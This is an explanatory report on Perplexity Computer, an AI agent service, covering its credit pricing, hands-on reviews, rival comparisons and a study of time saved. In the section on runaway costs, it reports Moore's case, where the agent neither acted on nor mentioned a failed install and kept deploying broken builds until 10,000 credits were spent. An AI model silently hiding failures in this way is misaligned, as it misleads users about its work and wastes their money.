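| Pro, $20 a month | No access | Access, with a one-time bonus of 4,000 credits | Weekly included use for paying subscribers, since 9 November |
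| Max, $200 a month | 10,000 credits a month, with a one-time bonus of 20,000 | 10,000 credits a month, with a one-time bonus of 35,000 | 10,000 a month is the latest published figure |

The launch figures and the bonus's 30-day expiry come from Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Computer Unveiled*. The June figures come from Zieminski's *Why Your Perplexity Credits Vanish (and How to Make 10K Last)* (2026). Perplexity seems to have raised the Max bonus soon after launch, since Zieminski had received 35,000 credits by 13 March. Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* lists 15,000 credits a month with Enterprise Max, which costs $325 per user.

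The bonus makes the first month a poor guide to later ones. Within 16 days of the launch, Zieminski had used 45,000 starting credits on automations, research and websites, and had bought more. At that pace, the 10,000 credits of an ordinary month would last less than four days. Unused monthly credits also do not roll over to the next month.

Perplexity has also changed which features use credits. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that by September, the Comet browser required Computer credits to operate web pages for the user. Pro subscribers objected because they were already paying for their plan, which then included no regular supply of credits. The weekly allowance for Pro arrived about eight weeks later. An advantage of a weekly allowance is that a single bad run can use up only one week's credits, but its value depends on its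 size, which subscribers can check in their account before they schedule anything.

### The price of one credit

The most recent published price for extra credits, recorded by Zieminski in June, is $5 for 500, or one cent each. Perplexity had already changed Computer's pricing twice by then, so the price may have changed again since.

One hands-on test used 226 credits for a single run. If the entire $200 Max fee is counted as payment for its 10,000 credits, each credit costs two cents and the run costs $4.52. The allowance would cover 44 such runs. Extra credits cost one cent each, so at that price the same run costs $2.26, and $200 would pay for 88 runs.

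| Way of counting | Price per credit | Cost of the 226-credit run |
|---|---|---|
| Extra credits | 1 cent | $2.26 |
| Max fee, all 10,000 credits used | 2 cents | $4.52 |
| Max fee, only 2,000 credits used | 10 cents | $22.60 |

The last row is plausible. Zieminski estimates that someone who runs a few research jobs a week uses 1,500 to 2,500 credits a month.

For credits alone, Max is poor value after the first month. A Pro subscriber who bought 10,000 extra credits would pay $120 in total, $80 less than a Max subscriber, if Pro's lower spending limit allowed it. Max is therefore worth buying only if its other features, such as Teammates, are worth the extra $80. The first month is different because, under June's terms, the Max bonus was 31,000 credits larger than the Pro bonus, a difference worth $310.

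Most everyday tasks cost much less than the 226-credit run. *I Tested Perplexity Computer Hard. Here's How I'd Save Credits Now* (Zieminski, 2026) reports 31 credits for writing the alternative text for one image, 37 for a simple summary, 44 for a product brainstorm and 61 for a research task with browsing. Automations cost 100 credits or more per run, so a daily one uses at least 3,000 a month, nearly a third of the Max allowance. These are one user's figures from March, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the orchestrator.

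### How costs run away

The worst recorded cases involve code. The agent can end a research job with an imperfect report, but if a website fails to build, the agent has a reason to try again. It changes the code, deploys it, reads the error message and changes the code again. If it has misunderstood the cause of the error, it can repeat this cycle until the credits run out.

Moore (2026), in *Perplexity Computer Review*, describes such a loop from the week after launch. Computer was building a basic website when the command that installs its code libraries failed. The agent did not act on the failure or mention it, and kept sending broken versions to Vercel, a hosting service, where each test build took two or three minutes. This used 10,000 credits. After Moore read the logs and repaired the installation by hand, the agent started a working test server in its sandbox and its work improved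 greatly.

Moore reports spending $200 on one page in two days, on top of the subscription. The 10,000 credits would account for that only if they cost two cents each in March, so either the price has since halved or the $200 covered more than that one loop. Moore's employer, Builder.io, sells a competing tool for building websites, which Moore recommends in the review. But the fault is specific and believable, and Karo was still warning of "expensive deployment loops" in November.

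As in the search loop, each round tends to cost more than the one before because the context keeps growing. Suppose a coding job starts with 20,000 tokens of context, each round adds 8,000, and input tokens cost $5 per million. The last column assumes a 90% discount on text the model has recently processed. Output would cost extra.

| Round | Input tokens in this round | Cost of this round | Total so far | Total with the discount |
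|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 10 | 92,000 | $0.46 | $2.80 | $0.69 |
| 20 | 172,000 | $0.86 | $9.60 | $1.73 |
| 40 | 332,000 | $1.66 | $35.20 | $5.01 |

Going from 20 rounds to 40 makes the job almost four times as expensive, or almost three times with the discount. These discounts often expire after a few minutes, so a loop that waits for a slow build may lose them. It is unclear how much of the discount is passed on to Computer customers.

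Compaction slows this growth, but it had a drawback in Moore's case. The agent kept track of the project through several compactions and dozens of failed builds. If it had lost track, it might have stopped sooner.

Long conversations also raise the cost of a task, even when nothing goes wrong. Zieminski ran the same audit of a website's search ranking in a new thread, where it cost about 40 credits, and at the fiftieth message of a long writing thread, where it cost 200 to 320. The results were equally good, so 80% to 88% of the higher price came from the unrelated conversation. Starting a new thread for each unrelated job avoids this expense and takes no technical skill.

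Some jobs are expensive because they are big. Zieminski cites a Reddit user who asked Computer to find and fix the bugs in 280,000 lines of Python. The run took about 40 minutes and used 21,000 credits, and an attempt to upload the result to GitHub used another 2,000. At one cent per credit, the total was $230. Reading the code once should account for only about $14 of that, assuming ten tokens per line and the price in the example above. Agents working in parallel can use credits quickly, so even a short run can be expensive.

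### What the spending controls can do

The credit system itself puts no ceiling on what one user can spend, as Sacra writes, but users can set a monthly spending cap, and Computer does not buy more credits automatically unless they switch that on. The cap applies to the month, not to each task, so a loop like Moore's could use a whole month's allowance at no extra charge and leave nothing for other jobs.

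When the credits run out or spending reaches the cap, a long task pauses and the bill stops growing. The user then has to decide whether to pay for the rest without knowing how much work remains. The Reddit user's job was still unfinished at 15,000 credits, and stopping there would have meant paying $150 for a partial repair. Waiting for next month's credits may not work, because the sandbox keeps a paused task's files and memory for at most a week. If a large job uses the last credits on a Friday, recurring work such as the marketing manager's Monday report may not get done.

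The live counter shows credits as Computer uses them. It helps most with an unfamiliar job, since a user who sees the count rise while the work isn't improving can stop the run. But the user has to be watching, and the count doesn't show whether a difficult job can succeed. The count may also lag slightly, because Perplexity bills for Claude after a short delay. In August, The AI Downside's *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit that a usage meter had disappeared from Perplexity's web app.

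Plan previews, added in May, let the user reject an oversized job before it starts, but an approved plan can still go wrong at the first step. For coding, the user could also tell the model to stop and report after three failed builds. That instruction would have targeted the problem in Moore's case, though the model might not follow it.

### Effort levels

Since 17 September, users have been able to set the effort level, from Light to Ultra, with a slider. According to Karo, the slider is available in the mobile app but not in the desktop apps. A higher level generally means a more expensive model or more reasoning, so each call costs more.

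The whole task may still cost less on a higher setting. Anthropic's teaching material on Claude's effort setting says that a strong model can solve a hard problem in one careful pass, while a cheaper one loses its price advantage through failed attempts. Anthropic earns more when customers choose its expensive models, but the arithmetic is sound. If an attempt costs c credits and succeeds with probability p, and the user repeats it until it works, the expected cost is c / p. Suppose a job costs 40 credits per attempt on Light and succeeds 40% of the time, while on High it costs 80 and succeeds 95% of the time. The expected cost is 100 credits on Light and about 84 on High. A simple summary that succeeds on either setting would cost twice as much on High.

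The effort level affects how Computer works on each step, but it doesn't cap the credits a task can use. The number of steps still depends on the job, and an agent could get stuck on a failed installation at either the Light or the Ultra level.

### Refunds and the missing price list

According to Karo, Perplexity refunds some charges but not others, so users can't count on getting credits back after a bad run. Billing faults are the easiest to prove. The AI Downside quotes a single Reddit complaint from a Max subscriber, who said that Perplexity had charged for the plan but supplied none of the promised credits. A receipt and an empty balance would confirm it. It is harder to argue for a refund after a loop like Moore's, because the models did the work, however useless it was, and Perplexity has to pay their makers either way. The task's log and a record of the credits used would help a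 user make the case.

Perplexity publishes no price list for tasks, and many of the other complaints stem from this. In March, Zieminski wrote that the company had explained credits in general terms but given no figures for particular tasks or workflows. She also works as a product manager, and she acknowledged that it is very hard to set predictable prices for a product with so many uses. In November, she advised programmers who need a fixed price per task to skip Computer.

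Even if Perplexity can't promise prices, it could publish the typical cost of common jobs, such as a competitor comparison or a ten-slide deck, along with the cost of the most expensive tenth of runs. It must have the records, since it bills for every run, and it already publishes average costs for benchmark tasks. It would need to update the figures whenever the default models changed.

Until then, users have to measure their own tasks, as Zieminski did with her test prompts. The marketing manager could run the price comparison three times, each in a new thread, and budget for the highest credit use plus a margin. If the runs used 60, 75 and 140 credits, a budget of 200 for each Monday would come to 800 credits in a month with four Mondays or 1,000 in a month with five.

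## What hands-on tests found

In most published tests of Computer, reviewers gave it some of their own work and described the results. Most of these reviewers sell something to their readers, such as a newsletter, courses, software or consulting. Their findings are more useful when readers know the task, its cost and the reviewer's financial interest.

### The first three weeks

Karo Zieminski tested Computer through the night after its launch on 25 February. By morning she had two small apps, four sets of research and one automation. Her review, *Perplexity Computer* (not the independent guide of the same title), is mostly about the apps. She uploaded a file with her newsletter's colours and typefaces and asked for a callout box, a frame that highlights a passage in an article. Once she liked the box, she asked for an app that makes more of them, previews them and exports them as image files.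 She then asked for a similar app for tables. Less than half an hour after she uploaded the file, both apps worked and were in her GitHub repository. She objected only to the watermark Perplexity had added to them.

Research is harder to check than apps like these, where anyone can see whether the border is the right colour. Karo Zieminski praised how widely Computer searched, but she did not say whether she had checked the facts in the four sets of research or how many credits the night's work used. She was already a fan of Perplexity's products, and she benefited from publishing early. In her November review, she reported that the launch-night article had 106,000 reads within 90 days.

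Moore published a much less favorable account on 4 March, after several days of using Computer for research, content work and building a website. A failed installation during the website build used up 10,000 credits, though the site eventually worked. The main difficulty was that Moore had to publish a test version for each visual check, whereas a developer working on their own machine sees changes almost immediately.

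Moore also had trouble with connectors. The connector for Vercel, a hosting service, lost its permission every session. The Ahrefs connector, for a search-marketing service, returned data on links to a site but no keyword research. Moore gave up on the GitHub connector and manually provided the agent with an access token, although Zieminski had sent both her apps to GitHub with one command.

The two reviewers probably had such different results with code because Zieminski built small, self-contained apps, while Moore's site used Payload CMS, a system for managing web content that depends on many code libraries. Moore called Computer the best ready-made tool they had tested for research, reports and scheduling. This mixed review suits Moore's employer, Builder.io, which competes with Computer in building websites but not in research.

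On 14 March, Ahmed (2026) reported on three business tasks in *I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week*. He is a developer who sells courses and consulting.

- **Partners for an automation business.** Computer quickly produced a clean presentation of five companies. But it favoured companies with affiliate programmes over those that served the same customers, which would have been more useful.
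- **A dashboard of ten speech-to-text companies.** This was the best result, a working page with prices, ratings and opinions from user reviews. It used 400 to 500 credits.
- **Business ideas from Reddit.** Computer noticed that many people worry about AI making things up, which suggested a market for tools that check AI output.

Another research job wasted about 200 credits because Computer took "high-growth" software companies to mean those with the most employees, when Ahmed wanted those with the fastest revenue growth. He complained that Computer never asked a question before starting a job all week. Singh had found that the product has a tool for asking questions, but Computer apparently did not use it when it should have.

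It is not always clear whose results these are. The March article credits the three scenarios to Jack Roberts, an entrepreneur who had reviewed Computer, and says that Ahmed ran similar tests. Ahmed's revised version, from late July or later, leaves Roberts out. It also adds a test from the same week, a search for 50 venture capital firms to approach for investment.

In that test, Computer produced a ranked spreadsheet in about 20 minutes, a task that had previously taken Ahmed six hours. It also found a public post in which a partner at one firm discussed the kind of business Ahmed was researching. But he does not say how many of the 50 entries were right. Checking all of them at three minutes each would take two and a half hours, reducing the time saved from about six hours to about three and a half.

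### Research with a fixed brief

DataCamp, which sells online courses in data and AI, ran a narrower test in May 2026, giving Computer a fixed prompt to compare eight coding tools. The run took 7 minutes and 59 seconds and used 225.71 credits, or $2.26 at one cent per credit. Computer produced a nearly finished table and a memo that needed about 30 minutes of editing.

The difference between the table and the memo makes sense, because a table cell usually has a definite answer, such as a price, while the writer of a memo has to decide what matters to a particular reader. Half an hour of editing at $40 an hour costs $20, almost nine times as much as the credits, so for a job like this, improving the draft could save more money than using fewer credits.

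Vargas (2026), in *Perplexity Computer Review (2026)*, describes four tests by an agency that builds custom AI products for businesses. In the largest, Computer compared five systems for managing customer relations, covering prices, user reviews, known weaknesses and six months of product updates. Five sub-agents on Claude Sonnet did the research, and Computer delivered an 18-page report after about 15 minutes.

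| Tester | Subject | Result | Credits | Credits per product or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataCamp | 8 coding tools | Table and memo | 226 | 28 |
| Ahmed | 10 speech-to-text companies | Dashboard | 400–500 | 40–50 |
| Vargas | 5 customer-relations systems | 18-page report | 810 | 162 |

The cost per item varied almost sixfold, apparently mostly because the testers wanted different amounts of detail. The models had also changed between some tests. In another of the agency's tests, Computer researched three topics in about six and a half minutes for only 73 credits. It followed an instruction in the prompt to mark any gaps instead of filling them with estimates. That instruction is useful to copy because a visible gap is much easier to deal with than an invented figure.

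The agency also had some success with code. It asked for a public web page that listed the open change requests in a GitHub repository and updated every day. The agent built the page in seven minutes, using 295 credits. Before publishing it, the agent opened the page in a browser, found a display fault on mobile screens and fixed it. Moore's agent could not run this kind of check until Moore repaired the installation.

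Computer produced a usable result on all four of the agency's tasks, but four tasks is a small sample. Even if Computer succeeded on only 47% of such tasks, it would succeed on all four about 5% of the time.

### Jobs that repeat

The agency's fourth test was a daily briefing on AI news. It followed its original instructions and used 817 credits over two days, plus 29 to cancel it. At that rate, a month of briefings would use more than 12,000 credits, although the two-day figure includes setup.

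In spring 2026, Wyndo, who writes a newsletter about AI, described a longer trial in *How I Am Testing Perplexity Computer Without Replacing Claude Code*. Wyndo had Computer collect statistics for the previous day's social posts every morning and enter them in a spreadsheet. The job ran for a few weeks without any manual updates, using about 200 credits a run.

The job lost much of the benefit of running in the cloud because Wyndo's own machine had to stay on. Only the account's owner can see how many people viewed a post, so Computer had to use the Comet browser on that machine, where Wyndo was logged in.

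Wyndo also had Computer suggest ideas for posts each morning, which used 200 to 300 credits. Running both jobs every day for 30 days would take 12,000 to 15,000 credits, more than the monthly allowance on Max. Wyndo estimated that switching from GPT-5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would make the statistics job 30% to 50% cheaper. Wyndo analysed the collected figures with Claude Code, which already had access to the newsletter's files and added no cost.

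The third test used Model Council to choose between two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, for a newsletter writer. The three models agreed that OpenClaw connects to more services and that Hermes is better at learning over time. But GPT-5.5 leaned towards OpenClaw for work across many tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred Hermes for recurring creative work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested using both. Wyndo found the disagreement more helpful than a single recommendation and thought it was worth 300 credits for a decision that would be hard to reverse.

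### The same tasks given to rival agents

The most direct comparison is *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Code vs Cowork vs Manus* (2026), from the newsletter AI Blew My Mind. In spring 2026, its writer gave the same two prompts to Perplexity Computer, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, and Manus, a general-purpose agent from another company.

One prompt was for a report on a property in New York, covering recent sales nearby, zoning, schools, transport and risks, with a source for every figure. The other was for a working app that finds AI news relevant to the user's industry and job. Four language models ranked the results without being told which agent had produced them, and another model combined their rankings into a verdict.

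| Agent | Rank, property report | Cost | Rank, news app | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1 | 901 credits | 1 | 396 credits |
| Claude Code | 2 | Not measured | 3 | Not measured |
| Claude Cowork | 3 | Not measured | 2 | Not measured |
| Manus (Lite version) | 4 | $0.56 | 4 | $0.47 |

The writer counts Computer's credits at two cents each, which puts the cost of the property report at $18. At the price of extra credits it would cost $9, still 16 times as much as the Manus report. But the Manus report was poor value because it included unrelated material about a marine terminal. According to the verdict, only Computer got the zoning code right. The judges marked Cowork down for qualifying its answer with "likely", though a user might prefer an answer marked as uncertain to a wrong one stated confidently.

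Computer's win on both tasks is only limited evidence that it is the best of the four agents. If all four were equally good, one of them would still win both tasks by chance a quarter of the time. The writer also acknowledges testing a weaker version of Manus than paying subscribers get. Finally, the tasks depended on finding current information on the web, which is Perplexity's speciality.

The judging of the news app is the weakest part. The writer gave the judges the four results with Computer first, and the final ranking matches the order in which they were given. Language models that act as judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the writer should have repeated the ranking with the order changed. The judges also called the 2026 dates in Claude Code's news a "catastrophic hallucination", but the test took place in 2026, so recent news should have had those dates. The judges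 were older models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and may have mistaken real events for invented ones.

The writer disagreed with part of the result, thinking that both Claude tools had made better-looking apps than Computer and that Claude Code had built a better app than Cowork. The test did not include any of OpenAI's agents.

Android Authority's *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant* (2026) compares Computer with Spark, Google's agent, after long use of both, but not on the same task. The reviewer liked Spark best inside Google's own services. When a mattress from Amazon turned out to be defective, Spark found the order in Gmail, tracked down a customer service address and drafted the complaint.

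Outside Google's services, the reviewer preferred Computer because it worked with more business software and checked its own work better. Spark missed a few of its own errors, which took some back-and-forth to correct. In August, Spark ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, so the difference may be due to the model as much as the rest of the product. The article compares Spark's price of $20 a month with $200 for Computer. By then, Pro subscribers could also use Computer for $20, but they had to buy most of their credits separately.

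### Zieminski's scores after nine months

Karo Zieminski's 12 November review covers a much longer period than any other test. She scored Computer in five categories after using it almost every day.

| Category | Score out of 10 | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research that ends in a finished document | 9 | Parallel sub-agents, cited sources and real files |
| Small apps and dashboards | 7 | Fast first versions, but costly loops when publishing them |
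| Automation and recurring work | 7 | It works, but the runs need checking |
| Privacy and security | 7 | A local mode on the Mac, but consumer data retention is on by default |
| Predictable cost | 5 | Plan previews and caps help, but the cost of a task still varies |
| Overall | 7.5 | Worth it for research-heavy work that the user reviews |

The five categories average 7.0, so the overall score of 7.5 must give extra weight to research. A programmer could reasonably weight the categories differently and get a lower score. Zieminski recommends Computer to analysts, product managers, writers and solo business owners. The scores are one experienced user's judgement rather than results from a fixed set of tasks, but nine months of use is long enough to include several model changes and plenty of bad runs.

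### Where the testers agree and where they differ

Every reviewer who tested structured research thought Computer did it well. Ahmed got the best results when he specified the number of companies, the facts to find and the format. He wrote one such brief in three minutes and estimated the research would have taken four to five hours by hand. A fixed structure reduces how much the orchestrator has to infer and makes missing facts show up as empty cells.

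The testers also agree that someone has to read the result. Ahmed spent 15 to 20 minutes on each complex task, partly to correct small errors in the company data. Android Authority praised Computer's own checks, which can catch more mistakes than a rival's and still miss some.

Coding goes worst when the user cannot see the work and the project depends on outside services. However, Zieminski wrote in her March article, *A Guide on How to Save Credits in Perplexity Computer*, that she had run into one of these loops only once, and lightly, despite building several websites and automations. Vargas also warns of the loops, but partly by retelling Moore's experience, so their two reviews are not independent evidence of the problem.

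The reviewers disagree about memory. In March, Moore wrote that Computer remembers things across sessions, while Ahmed wrote that every task starts from nothing. They may have used it differently, since a long thread keeps its context and a new task may not.

Reviewers disagree most about the price. Android Authority's reviewer thought nobody would regret paying $200 a month. Vargas estimates that Claude Cowork does about 80% of what Computer does for a tenth of the price, but did not test the two on the same tasks. *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Code vs Cowork vs Manus* recommends Claude to anyone who can afford only one product, even though Computer won both of the article's tests. Wyndo likewise keeps most work in Claude Code and uses Computer for jobs that should start automatically.

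### Complaints that later releases addressed

Some of the early criticism is out of date. Ahmed predicted in March that Perplexity would add a planning step within six months, and it did so in about seven weeks.

| Early complaint | Later change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No plan or question before the work starts | Plan previews in May | A user can still approve a bad plan |
| No memory between tasks | Brain, by July | The user has to check what it has learned |
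| Unreliable connectors | Some improvement, according to Vargas | Less common services still cause trouble |
| Loops that use up credits | Plan previews and monthly caps | No cap for a single task |

For Max subscribers, Teammates also address the complaint about memory.

A recent date on a review is not a reliable sign that its contents are current. In a revised review, Ahmed mentions that the Windows version began to reach Max subscribers on 28 July, but still states that Pro subscribers have no access and that Computer has no memory. Vargas states in a review updated on 3 November that Perplexity has not announced a Windows version. Checking a complaint against the release notes can show whether it still applies.

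### What these tests cannot show

Unlike a review, *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test. It turns an archive of real workplace sessions into 852 repeatable tasks, each with its original files and marking rules. On 120 tasks checked by hand, the best combination of harness and model, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 0.663 out of 1. The researchers also recorded cost and running time. They did not release the tasks because the sessions contain confidential material, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. But it covers enough work to give a useful average, and it would show if an agent did well on dashboards but badly on spreadsheets.

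Most reviewers of Computer ran each task once and chose the tasks themselves, usually from work they already understood and expected an agent to handle. This choice of tasks probably makes the typical result look better than it would for an ordinary customer. But a run that wastes thousands of credits makes a better story than one that works, so the reviews probably include too many severe failures as well. They show the range of possible outcomes but are a poor guide to how often each occurs.

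The human reviewers also knew which product they were judging. Someone who pays $200 a month for Computer, or writes for readers who want news about it, may forgive a mistake that they would count against a rival. Blind grading by people who know the subject would solve this, and an estate agent could have graded the property report in an afternoon.

The time savings are mostly estimates too. Ahmed compared the 20-minute investor search with six hours he had spent on similar work before, and none of these reviewers timed a person doing the same task without an agent.

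## What a study of real use found about time and cost

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, June 2026) estimates how much time Computer saves, using Perplexity's records of thousands of sessions. Jeremy Yang was then at Harvard Business School, and the other three authors worked for Perplexity. The paper's most quoted result is that Computer cut the average task from 269 minutes to 36. The records cover what users asked for and what the agents did, but not how long a person would have needed without Computer, so the 269-minute figure depends on assumptions.

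### When it pays to delegate

The study starts from a simple model of cost. Handing a job to an agent takes more effort at the start, because the user has to describe the whole job, and the result needs checking. Each step then costs less, because the agent does it. A step is a small piece of work such as a lookup or a calculation. The cost of a job with s steps is

C(s) = f + m × s,

where f is the fixed cost of the job and m is the cost of each step. Let f₁ and m₁ be the costs with Search, and f₂ and m₂ the costs with Computer. The model assumes that f₂ is larger than f₁ and that m₂ is smaller than m₁. Computer is cheaper when f₂ + m₂ × s < f₁ + m₁ × s, which rearranges to

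s > (f₂ − f₁) / (m₁ − m₂).

In the paper's invented example, Search has a fixed cost of 1 and costs 17 per step, while Computer has a fixed cost of 18 and costs 1 per step. Computer costs less when a task exceeds the threshold of (18 − 1) / (17 − 1), or about 1.06 steps.

| Steps in the job | Cost with Search | Cost with Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 52 | 21 |
| 10 | 171 | 28 |

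In the study's estimates from real sessions, a step takes 2.66 minutes with Search and 0.46 with Computer. If asking Search a question takes one minute, and briefing Computer and checking its work takes ten, the two take the same total time at (10 − 1) / (2.66 − 0.46), or about 4.1 steps. Computer would therefore save time on tasks of five or more steps.

Under the model, people with an agent should also take on longer jobs. A user's budget of 87 would not cover the ten-step job with Search but would easily cover it with Computer. Yang and colleagues could not test whether such jobs are worth doing, because the records do not include the jobs' value.

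The model leaves out the risk of a wrong result. If Computer's failure rate is higher than that of a person with Search by d, and each failure adds L minutes, the threshold becomes (f₂ − f₁ + d × L) / (m₁ − m₂). If d is 10 percentage points and L is 60 minutes, the threshold rises from 4.1 steps to 6.8.

### How the study matched requests

People tend to send quick questions to Search and long jobs to Computer, so a comparison of average sessions would reflect differences in the tasks as well as the products. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for people who had sent nearly the same request to both. They sampled 100,000 users of both products between 27 February and 27 May 2026. For each user, they compared the first message of every eligible Computer session with the first messages of up to 100 recent Search sessions.

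Software turned each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers measured how similar two messages were by the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b, (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They kept only pairs with a cosine above 0.99, a threshold that allowed for small differences in punctuation and formatting. They then drew 10,000 of these pairs at random, which came from 8,357 users.

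The study left out Computer sessions in which the agent only looked things up, and kept those that used at least one "do" tool, for example to run code, create a file, operate a website or act through a connector. This makes sense for studying what an agent adds, but it also removes the sessions in which Computer did little more than Search, so the results do not describe the average Computer session.

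The study matched sessions only on their first message. Computer sessions averaged 5.3 user messages and Search sessions 2.8, so the sessions in some pairs may have ended up as different jobs. If many users repeated a request in Computer because Search had disappointed them, the pairs also contain too many tasks that Search does badly.

### What the records show

| Matched sessions | Search | Computer |
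|---|---|---|
| Average machine time | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Median machine time | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Sessions that paused for the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions that the user interrupted | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Sessions that used a connector | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| Replies followed by clear dissatisfaction | 2.9% | 1.3% |

The machine times are the most reliable of these figures, though the researchers capped each session at three hours. The median of nine minutes describes a typical job better than the average, which a few very long runs pull up. A slower model would also lengthen a run, so a longer run is not in itself a benefit.

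Fewer than one Computer session in twelve used a connector, so most of these users apparently wanted research, files or code.

Computer asked an open clarifying question in 16.9% of sessions. Ahmed's complaint that it never asked him one fits this rate, because a user who ran ten jobs would have about a 16% chance of seeing none.

The researchers measured dissatisfaction by what users did after each reply, such as correcting it, reporting an error or asking again. In a sample of 1,000 pairs in which both sessions had several messages, users sent 7.1 follow-ups per session to Search and 8.4 to Computer. At the rates in the table, that makes about 0.21 clearly dissatisfied messages per Search session and 0.11 per Computer session, so Computer's longer sessions do not explain its lower rate.

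This signal cannot detect an error that the user misses. If the marketing manager accepts a wrong competitor price and sends out the slides, the session counts as satisfactory. The signal also doesn't count a user as dissatisfied if they give up without sending another message.

The paper also claims that Computer shifts people's follow-ups towards checking and extending the work, but the shift is small. Requests to verify something rose from 9.7% to 10.5% of follow-ups, and requests to add to the result rose from 12.5% to 14.2%.

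### Where the 269 and 36 minutes come from

Yang and colleagues estimated how long a person with Search would have needed to do the work of each Computer session by assigning a number of minutes to each kind of tool call. Web searches and reading counted as zero because Search already does them. A terminal command counted as 5 minutes, editing a file as 10, and writing a new file or running a code snippet as 15. The total averaged 269 minutes per session.

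Suppose that Computer makes the manager's slide deck with 12 terminal commands, three new files, four edits and one export. The method counts these as 60, 45, 40 and 2 minutes of human work, or 147 minutes in total. But the manager would probably not use a terminal. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks and found that agents write programs even for visual work such as design, while people usually work in ordinary application windows. Adding up times for an agent's steps therefore measures how long a person would need to copy them, which may be much longer than the person would take to do the job their own way.

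The method also overstates the human time when the agent works inefficiently. If the agent runs the same failing command 20 times, those calls add 100 minutes to the estimate, and the paper mentions no deduction for failed calls. On the other hand, the method understates the human time by leaving out the time a person would need to read Search's answers and plan the work.

The 36 minutes consist of about 26 minutes of machine time and a fixed 10 minutes for the user to write the request and review the result.

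| Part of the calculation | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's machine time | 26 minutes | Measured, with the three-hour limit |
| Number and kind of tool calls | Varies by session | Measured |
| Human time per call | 0 to 15 minutes | Assumed |
| Time to brief and check Computer | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Human time with Search | 269 minutes | Measured calls × assumed minutes |
| Second estimate of human time | 227 minutes | Estimated by a language model |
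| Hourly wage | $25 to $67 | US government statistics, matched to the topic |

For the second estimate, a language model read only the request and estimated how long a skilled professional with Search would take. The two averages are close overall but differ in programming, where the tool method gives 596 minutes and the language model's estimate works out at about 260. This gap is consistent with repeated commands inflating the tool method's count, since agents retry most often when working on code.

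Yang and colleagues also interviewed 25 active users, who estimated that Computer made their work between 5 and more than 300 times faster, with a median of about 25 times. Because the interviews covered only active users, they probably left out people who had found Computer useless.

The estimated cost fell by 94%, a larger drop than in time, mainly because the calculation includes wages for only 10 of the 36 minutes. At $46 an hour, the study's wage for business tasks, 269 minutes of work cost $206 and 10 minutes cost $7.67. The models add $4 to $10 per task. With $5 for the models, the total is $12.67, or 6% of the original cost. The price a customer pays in credits may differ.

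### The saving under less favourable assumptions

The researchers tested how wrong their assumptions could be before Computer's advantage disappeared. Computer still saved time on average unless their estimate of human minutes per call was too high by a factor of about 7, or their estimate of 10 minutes for oversight was too low by a factor of about 24. For cost, those factors were 16 and 26. These margins are wide, but the researchers changed only one assumption at a time, and both could be wrong together.

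If the true human time is 269 / k minutes and the user spends v minutes briefing and checking, the share of time saved is 1 − (26 + v) × k / 269. The table below uses this formula, again with $46 an hour and $5 for the models.

| Assumptions | Search and a person | Computer and a person | Time saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own | 269 min | 36 min | 87% | 94% |
| 30 minutes of oversight | 269 min | 56 min | 79% | 86% |
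| Human time one third as long | 90 min | 36 min | 60% | 82% |
| Both changes | 90 min | 56 min | 38% | 59% |
| One third, and 60 minutes of oversight | 90 min | 86 min | 4% | 26% |

Half an hour of oversight is realistic for a written report, since DataCamp's tester spent about that long editing a memo. There is also some reason to divide the human time by three. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a language model estimate how long work that engineers did with Claude Code would have taken them without it. When METR compared 34 of these estimates with people's own, the model was typically within a factor of two or three, and most of its errors were overestimates.

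If both changes hold and one result in five is so bad that the user has to do the job by hand, the time saved drops from 38% to about 18%. Computer would still be useful, especially as the user can do something else while it runs.

### Time saved on work that nobody needed

Even a correct estimate of how long a task would take a person can exaggerate the benefit, because people ask for more when the work takes them less effort. For example, the manager might have spent half an hour on a plain price table without Computer, but instead asks Computer for a 20-slide deck that would take four hours by hand. The study's method would count most of those four hours as time saved, although the manager would never have spent them.

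*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". In METR's transcript study, one person said that 3.5 of 8 pieces of work would not have happened without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. METR therefore treats its estimated speedups, which ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across seven staff members, as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI likewise describes its estimate for engineers who use Codex as a soft upper limit.

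The jobs an agent speeds up are also only part of anyone's work. In a separate note on task substitution, METR (2026) calculates that making tasks five times faster would raise output by about 17% if those tasks account for 11% of the work (0.11 × ln 5). A company would be seriously mistaken to read "87% less time" as a forecast for its staff.

### Did people take on new kinds of work?

Yang and colleagues consider the wider range of tasks more important than the speed. This time they compared what the same people asked of the two products without matching the requests.

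| Requests | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the user's main occupation | 50% | 59% |
| Create something new | 26% | 50% |
| Fields of knowledge needed, on average | 1.74 | 2.40 |
| Need three or more fields | 17% | 51% |

The figures clearly show that people use Computer to make things more often than they use Search to do so. They are weaker evidence that people started doing work they hadn't done before, because someone who now asks Computer for a spreadsheet may previously have made one in Excel.

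The figures on occupation are also biased. The researchers did not know users' occupations, so they inferred them from the most common topic of each person's searches. Suppose someone is equally interested in marketing and finance, and six of their ten searches are about marketing. The researchers would class this person as a marketer and count 40% of the searches as outside the field. The expected share of the person's Computer use outside marketing would be 50%, even though they use both products in the same way. The bias should be smaller for people with many searches, but it could account for part of the nine-point gap.

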